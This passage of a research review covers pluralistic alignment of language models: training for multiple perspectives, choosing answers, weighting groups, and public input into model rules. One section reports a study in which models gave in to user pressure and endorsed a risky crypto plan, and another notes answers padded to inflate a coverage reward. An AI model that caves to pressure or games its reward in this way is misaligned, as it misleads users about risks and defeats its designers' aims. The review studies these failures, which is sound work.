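1. Use SFT to teach the model a format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user.
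2. Have the model write several answers to the same prompt.
3. Match each listed perspective to a reference perspective. A match counts only if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough, and no reference can match twice.
4. Reward each answer for the share of references it matches, for avoiding repetition and for keeping to the format. Then train the model on these rewards with GRPO.

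The reward gives coverage up to five times the weight of avoiding repetition. The methods in the previous section could lose the minority's view when optimisation concentrated on one kind of answer. This approach avoids that problem because the answer with the highest reward contains several views.

The table compares results on two tests. The first is the researchers' own, in which a language-inference model gave a score out of 100 for the match with the reference perspectives. The second is an adapted version of the Overton benchmark.

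| System | Own test | Overton benchmark, scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several views | 27.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the new method | 47.2 | 0.43 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.44 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests. It beat GPT-5.4 only on the first, probably because that test drew on the same kind of machine-written perspectives as the training data. The scores in the last column come from an AI judge and an altered test, so they aren't comparable with those from the human study.

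### Letting the user choose

A combined answer still has to decide how much space each view gets. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, analyse a system that instead generates k complete answers and lets the user pick one. They compare it with any rival that gives a single answer, and measure how often a randomly chosen person likes the best of the k answers at least as much as the rival's. For every k, they prove, there is a distribution of answers from which k independent draws achieve at least

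k / (k + 1).

That is 50% with one answer, 75% with three and 90% with nine, and it approaches 100% as k grows. The proof uses a game:

1. Let k + 1 players each choose a distribution and draw one answer from it. A random person picks a favourite, and whoever supplied it wins. Nobody wins a tie.
2. The players' positions are identical, so the game has an equilibrium in which they all use the same distribution.
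3. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.
4. No player can gain by switching to another distribution. A rival facing k draws from the equilibrium distribution therefore also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, whatever it answers.

No method can guarantee more in general. If every possible ranking of the answers is equally common, each of any k + 1 different answers is the favourite of an equal share of people. So 1/(k + 1) of people prefer the rival's answer to all k answers shown, unless it is already one of them, which becomes unlikely when there are many possible answers.

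Showing the user several answers may not help if the model was trained in the ordinary way. If 90% of families want a secular consolation and 10% want a religious one, Nash learning produces the secular reply every time, so a second answer adds nothing. Cai and Zheng prove that Nash learning's guarantee can stay barely above 50% no matter how many answers the user sees.

With k = 2, the model in their equilibrium gives the secular reply 75% of the time in this example. A religious family would find a religious reply in 44% of pairs, instead of never. But many pairs would contain two replies of the same kind, so only about 89 families in 100 would see the kind they want, slightly fewer than if the model always gave the secular reply. Showing one reply of each kind would satisfy all 100. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers already train models to write one answer at a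 time. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for diverse answers may be a simple way to avoid duplicates.

The guarantee is weak for small groups. If a rival always gave the favourite answer of a 10% minority, everyone in that minority would prefer the rival whenever the k answers lacked that favourite. The theorem therefore assures the minority an even chance of seeing its favourite only when k reaches 19. The theorem also assumes that users read all the answers and recognise the one they like best. The right distribution may also be hard to find, because repeated play between copies of a model is not guaranteed in general to reach the equilibrium when k is above 1.

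### False balance and length

Some questions shouldn't get several answers. The controversies Lake and colleagues use include whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a model that answered both yes and no would count as more pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a system can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones, so they want tests to check validity as well as coverage.

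Neither the Overton benchmark nor Fu and colleagues' reward directly penalizes invented views. Both measure how many of the reference views an answer includes, and an invented view doesn't lower the score unless it repeats another view. The benchmark's weighted score reduces the influence of rare opinions, but popularity is a poor test of factual claims, such as whether aspirin is safe for a child with a fever. A natural addition would be to measure the share of an answer's views that have real support, from evidence on factual questions and from actual communities on questions of faith.

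Covering more views doesn't necessarily make an answer seem fairer either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage on the political questions tended to be the ones people in an earlier study had judged more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Seven models are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible because a vague centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anyone.

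Length limits how many views an answer can practically show. The PRISM questions in the benchmark had about seven viewpoints each, so an answer that covered them all would be long. Training can make answers even longer. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept growing as the model padded them to raise its coverage score. With the reward, length levelled off and coverage was no lower. Offering a choice of complete answers still leaves the user with a lot to read. A short reply with an offer to explain other beliefs would suit many people better, but it would score poorly on a test that looks only at the first answer.

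### When the user pushes back

A model that presents several views in its first answer may not keep doing so. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions, and found that the models covered systematically less of that range once the user revealed a belief. To test what happens when the user insists, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user asks for guidance while expressing an opinion, then demands agreement with a stronger version of it without offering a new argument.

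In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model first explains the danger, but after the user calls it too cautious, it endorses the plan. A test that pooled the two replies would find both caution and confidence, even though the model no longer opposed the plan by the end.

Three annotators scored each second reply as S × G × R. S is 1 if the reply presents its view as one among several, and G is 1 if it names the opposing view or evidence. R is 1 if the model keeps its position and gives reasons or changes it because of a new argument, 0 if it changes it because of pressure, and one half for mixed cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73% of conversations and had an average score of 0.21. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, did so in 81% and averaged 0.14. Both models changed their positions under pressure most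 readily on interpersonal and professional questions, where there are few facts to support a position.

These figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so some movement towards the user may have been reasonable. The annotators also had to label ambiguous changes of position as giving in, which inflates that category, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their figure for it as a lower bound. They call the study illustrative, and newer models have replaced the two they tested.

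Dropping a view at the user's request is also different from denying that anyone holds it. If the parent says, "We're Catholic, just help me tell them he's in heaven," a model that leaves out the secular view is being steerable, as it should be. The failure that worries Vishwarupe and colleagues would occur if the parent insisted that no decent family could believe anything else and the model agreed.

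## Choosing the groups, their weights and the limits

If a chatbot offers a bereaved parent several consolations, someone still has to choose which ones. Likewise, a developer who trains a model for each group, or matches a model to a population's views, has to decide whose views count, how much they count and which ones to leave out. Better algorithms can't settle these questions, because the answers determine what an algorithm should aim for.

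### Whose preferences define success

Distributional pluralism is not the only kind that needs a named population. Wu and Bodhwani argue that every claim of pluralism must state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, one country or a subgroup such as older women. The choice matters because errors about different groups can cancel out, as in their example of a model that swaps the preferences of two equal groups. When groups don't overlap, the figure for the whole population is a weighted average:

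population share = Σ (group's share of the population) × (share within the group).

The table works through the example for a religious consolation.

| | People who want it | Model's rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. A complete reversal would be strange in practice, but a model that ignored the groups and gave everybody a religious consolation half the time would also match the national figure while being off by 0.3 for each group.

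Countries are still reasonable groups to use because they have large, carefully drawn survey samples and their people share laws and schools. Agarwal and colleagues had evaluators judge what was typical of their own country, partly because a small panel can't represent a nation and partly because the researchers treat culture as a tendency of a population. But under that definition, a model can be well aligned with a country and still suit few of its dissenters.

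Smaller groups describe their members better but are harder to measure. The surveys behind Wu and Bodhwani's PLURAL dataset typically have at least 1,200 respondents per country. Dividing 1,200 people by sex, four age bands and three levels of education gives 24 subgroups with an average of 50 people each. In a subgroup of 50, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for the full sample. A model trained on such small samples could learn differences between groups that are due only to chance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using labels such as age and religion to define and check a reference population, without assuming that everyone with the same label shares a view.

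Their review also found that, of the 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference group, none tested Overton pluralism separately by country or subgroup. A model's list of reasonable views could therefore satisfy a general sample but omit views that older women or rural Egyptians consider obvious.

### When a norm and a preference conflict

Even when a developer has chosen the right group, a user may not want what the group expects. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied such conflicts in *Whose Norms?* In one of their scenarios, a guest at a dinner in India should wait for the host but would like to start while the food is hot. A model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. They took norms from two datasets, covering 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicted with each. They also varied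 whether the guest, the host or both wanted to ignore the norm.

The six main models behaved very differently. Llama 3.1 8B allowed personal preferences most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people would rather have ignored it.

Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, shifted the models in different directions. It made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more willing. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms, with Mistral moving furthest. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the user's wishes, while training for respect and appropriateness may favour norms. They did not test this explanation, and base models may also respond differently to the question format. Still, if post-training pushed every model towards Western individualism,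 all of them would probably have become more permissive.

The models also allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. They were strictest when both people came from the same country. So a woman in Cairo who wanted to break with a local custom might get less support than a woman in Chicago with a similar wish. A developer could defend this as respect for local culture, since breaking a norm may have worse social consequences in Cairo, though the woman is probably better placed than the model to judge those consequences.

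The researchers asked 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in the same conflicts and what they thought was socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country. People may see more agreement in foreign cultures than members do, so asking outsiders, or a model trained on outsiders' descriptions, what a culture's norm is could be misleading.

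Models often picked the option that most participants chose, but they were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and the participants' uncertainty was 0.24. Telling the models a participant's country, age and gender made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

The results also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Llama and GPT were the most permissive models in the main test, but when given the same survey questions as people, they followed norms more often than people did. Another limitation is that the test forces a choice between the norm and the preference. A helpful assistant might respect both by suggesting that the guest politely ask whether to begin, but the test doesn't offer that option.

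### How much each person counts

Suppose 80% of families are secular and 20% are devout, and a developer has to choose one default reply for parents who don't mention their beliefs. The table shows how much each group values three possible replies, on a common scale from 0 to 1, and each reply's score under three weighting rules.

| Reply | Secular families | Devout families | Equal weight per person | Equal weight per group | Worst-off group |
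|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Religious | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.65 | **0.6** |

Each rule selects a different reply, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The best-known argument for weighting people equally comes from John Harsanyi, who also proved the theorem about averaging utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes his thought experiment, in which someone chooses for a society without knowing which of its members they will be. If that person is equally likely to be anyone and is neutral about risk, they should choose the option with the highest average utility. But a small group can then lose on every question that divides it from the majority. Devout families would get the secular default on bereavement, and probably on marriage and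 schooling.

Giving each group equal weight prevents this, much as a federation may give each state the same number of seats. It treats each culture as having a claim that does not depend on the size of its population. But each devout person in the example then counts four times as much as each secular person. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer listed atheists and agnostics separately, with the same values as before, the secular reply would score 0.70 and the religious one 0.67, and the default would change.

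A developer can adopt this rule without meaning to. PLURAL has the same number of respondents from every country, so anyone who pooled all its data to train one model would give Zimbabwe as much influence as India. Ordinary reward fitting applies none of the three rules. It weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who makes 100 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who makes 10.

Priority for the worst-off is the principle behind the max-min training described earlier. It is most appealing when one group faces a serious harm and the rest face a small inconvenience. In the example, though, it gives the secular majority a reply worth 0.6 instead of 1.0 to protect a minority of one in five.

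A less strict version gives extra weight to people who are badly off but doesn't ignore everyone else. For instance, a developer could average the square roots of people's utilities, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with low utility. The secular reply, the majority's favourite, would then win again by a smaller margin, scoring 0.86 against 0.79 for the neutral reply and 0.77 for the religious one.

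Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a weighting rule is only a procedure, and that the best procedure may weight people differently from the ultimate goal. A developer who cares equally about everyone might still give more weight to Jewish annotators when deciding whether a text is antisemitic, because the targets of a harm often know more about it. A majority that doesn't recognise an antisemitic trope will mark it as harmless, so the extra weight can make the judgements more accurate. This argument is weaker for the bereaved parent, because devout families have no special knowledge of what secular families need.

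### Reflecting a population and protecting its members

Some survey respondents in Kenya said that a man may be justified in beating his wife. An assistant that gave Kenyan users advice in the same proportions as those answers would sometimes defend such violence.

One can argue that a developer who claims to represent Kenyans should not remove the answers it dislikes. The people who write lists of rights and safety rules also have their own cultures. If a company overrides a population on every question the company considers important, its pluralism covers only matters of taste. A limit can also affect more answers than its authors intended. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training is why their country models hardly changed on gender equality, a subject that includes many disagreements far milder than the one about violence.

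The reply is that the wife is Kenyan too, and while an average of national opinion may include her answer, it doesn't protect her from the majority or from her husband. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including under oppression. Her survey answer may therefore understate what she would want if she had a real alternative.

Developers can resolve part of the conflict by treating simulating opinion and giving advice as separate tasks, because only a simulation needs to reproduce the real spread of people's answers, including the objectionable ones.

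One proposal for advice is to apply a short list of rules to everyone and leave people free beyond them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people need to agree mainly about uses of AI that seriously affect others. Little is lost if people use systems with different values when those systems affect hardly anyone else. Which consolation a parent chooses has little effect outside the family, whereas advice that encourages violence affects other people too. But people also disagree about what harms others. Some devout people think secular teaching harms children, and some secular people think the same of religious teaching.

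Developers can also let users steer within fixed limits, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Users can change an assistant's tone without asking directly, but they must explicitly tell it to depart from its default of objectivity. The assistant can then give a devout parent a religious reply on request without also encouraging a violent husband. This approach does little for users who don't know they can ask, and the company still sets the limits.

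A veto works differently because it lets the people affected by a use refuse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show that they think the copying is fair or that the writers would agree to it. The paper suggests that copyright holders might therefore have a right to refuse. If every objection counted as a veto, a chatbot could say very little, so somebody would have to decide which objections are reasonable.

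### Agreed roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target of alignment at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them. Preferences change over time, and people sometimes can't rank two options.
2. When a person's preferences change or conflict, the preferences alone don't determine which of them an assistant should serve.
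3. Annotators usually don't report what they personally want anyway. They judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless.
4. Preferences are therefore evidence about standards, and the standards make a better target.
5. The right standards depend on a system's role, and the people with a stake in the system should negotiate them.

The paper sketches some possible standards for a general assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what the user values. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It gives the user's deeper values priority over a passing request, and it respects the interests of others.

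Such standards would help with the parent's question. An assistant could ask what the family believes instead of assuming, or offer wording for more than one belief. Devout and secular people could both accept that as good conduct, even if they never agree about where the grandfather is, so training would not need to find the most popular view of the afterlife.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their proposal on contractualism, a family of theories in which a rule is justified if the people it affects could reasonably accept it. They also argue on political grounds that no developer with a realistic chance of building powerful AI has an incentive to serve all of humanity impartially, but that developers and users with different interests can each benefit from shared rules. They add that a limited list of rules is easier to debate than a scale that ranks every possible outcome.

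People may not agree. The paper proposes that a system could then follow the rules they would agree to if they negotiated. This is sometimes necessary even when people do agree, because real agreements never cover every situation. But somebody has to predict the outcome of that imaginary negotiation, and the prediction may have the same cultural slant as the training data.

Ideas about what makes a good assistant also differ between cultures. The proposed ideal emphasizes personal autonomy, a value near the self-expression end of the Inglehart–Welzel map. A family that expects elders to decide how to explain a death might want an assistant to suggest consulting the elders first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't settle the standards themselves and that society must do so collectively. They describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for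 any single claim.

### Asking the public

Developers have tried several times to let the public help write the standards. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for gathering the views of large groups, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the team then turned the results into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. The exercise showed that public input can be used to train a model, but it included people from only one country.

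*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tries to collect the values behind people's opinions. It tested its method with 500 Americans, 89.1% of whom felt that the process represented them well. The paper covers how to collect and reconcile values, but not how to train a model on the result. People who feel well represented by the process may still be dissatisfied with the answers of a model trained on that result.

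OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. Three reflected different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

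The 80% figure probably overstates how widely people support the rules. Participants had to read English, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the rules had learned from human preferences. OpenAI also looked for preferences that participants shared, and acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures disagree.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says that OpenAI revised its wording on political content, declined to allow tailored political content and deferred a proposal about erotica. The process immediately changed only a document that guides training, not a model. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It had reasons not to adopt every majority view, since participants judged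 each prompt separately and could not see risks such as mass political manipulation.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published *CoVal*, a dataset based on the criteria that people in the same study used to judge answers. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps, for each prompt, up to four criteria that have high average ratings and are meant to be compatible. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

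The scoring rule for the full version weights each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single rater. When someone added a criterion, only that person rated it, so a concern that the researchers had not anticipated starts at a disadvantage, even if many others would have shared it.

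To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the scores matched the order of about 75% of pairs. One would expect this gap when people disagree, because a single score can match the group's average while missing many members' choices. Hitzig and colleagues used the dataset to compare existing GPT-5 models, not to train a new one.

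One of their prompts shows how this stage can exclude a minority's view. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". In the shorter version, one of the four criteria requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another requires it to avoid personal opinions. A parent with traditional beliefs might object to the first, and the two are hard to satisfy together. Many people would defend the first criterion as a protection for a child who may be gay. If it is one, it belongs among the limits, where a developer would have to justify it openly rather than rely on a high average rating.

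The results of all these exercises also depend on who takes part. Teams that OpenAI funded to test ways of gathering public input found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Most of the teams also had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology. Those people may use chatbots less today, but the rules could still apply to them later.

A deeper objection is that the company keeps the final decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, arguing that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. The companies can reply that they have to choose some default before a democratic procedure exists, and that publishing it lets people object. That reply is stronger if public input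 can change a rule against the company's wishes, but OpenAI's internal reviewers could reject any proposal. A binding public vote would meet the objection, but it would also let a majority decide how an assistant treats everyone else, so voters' power would need limits too.
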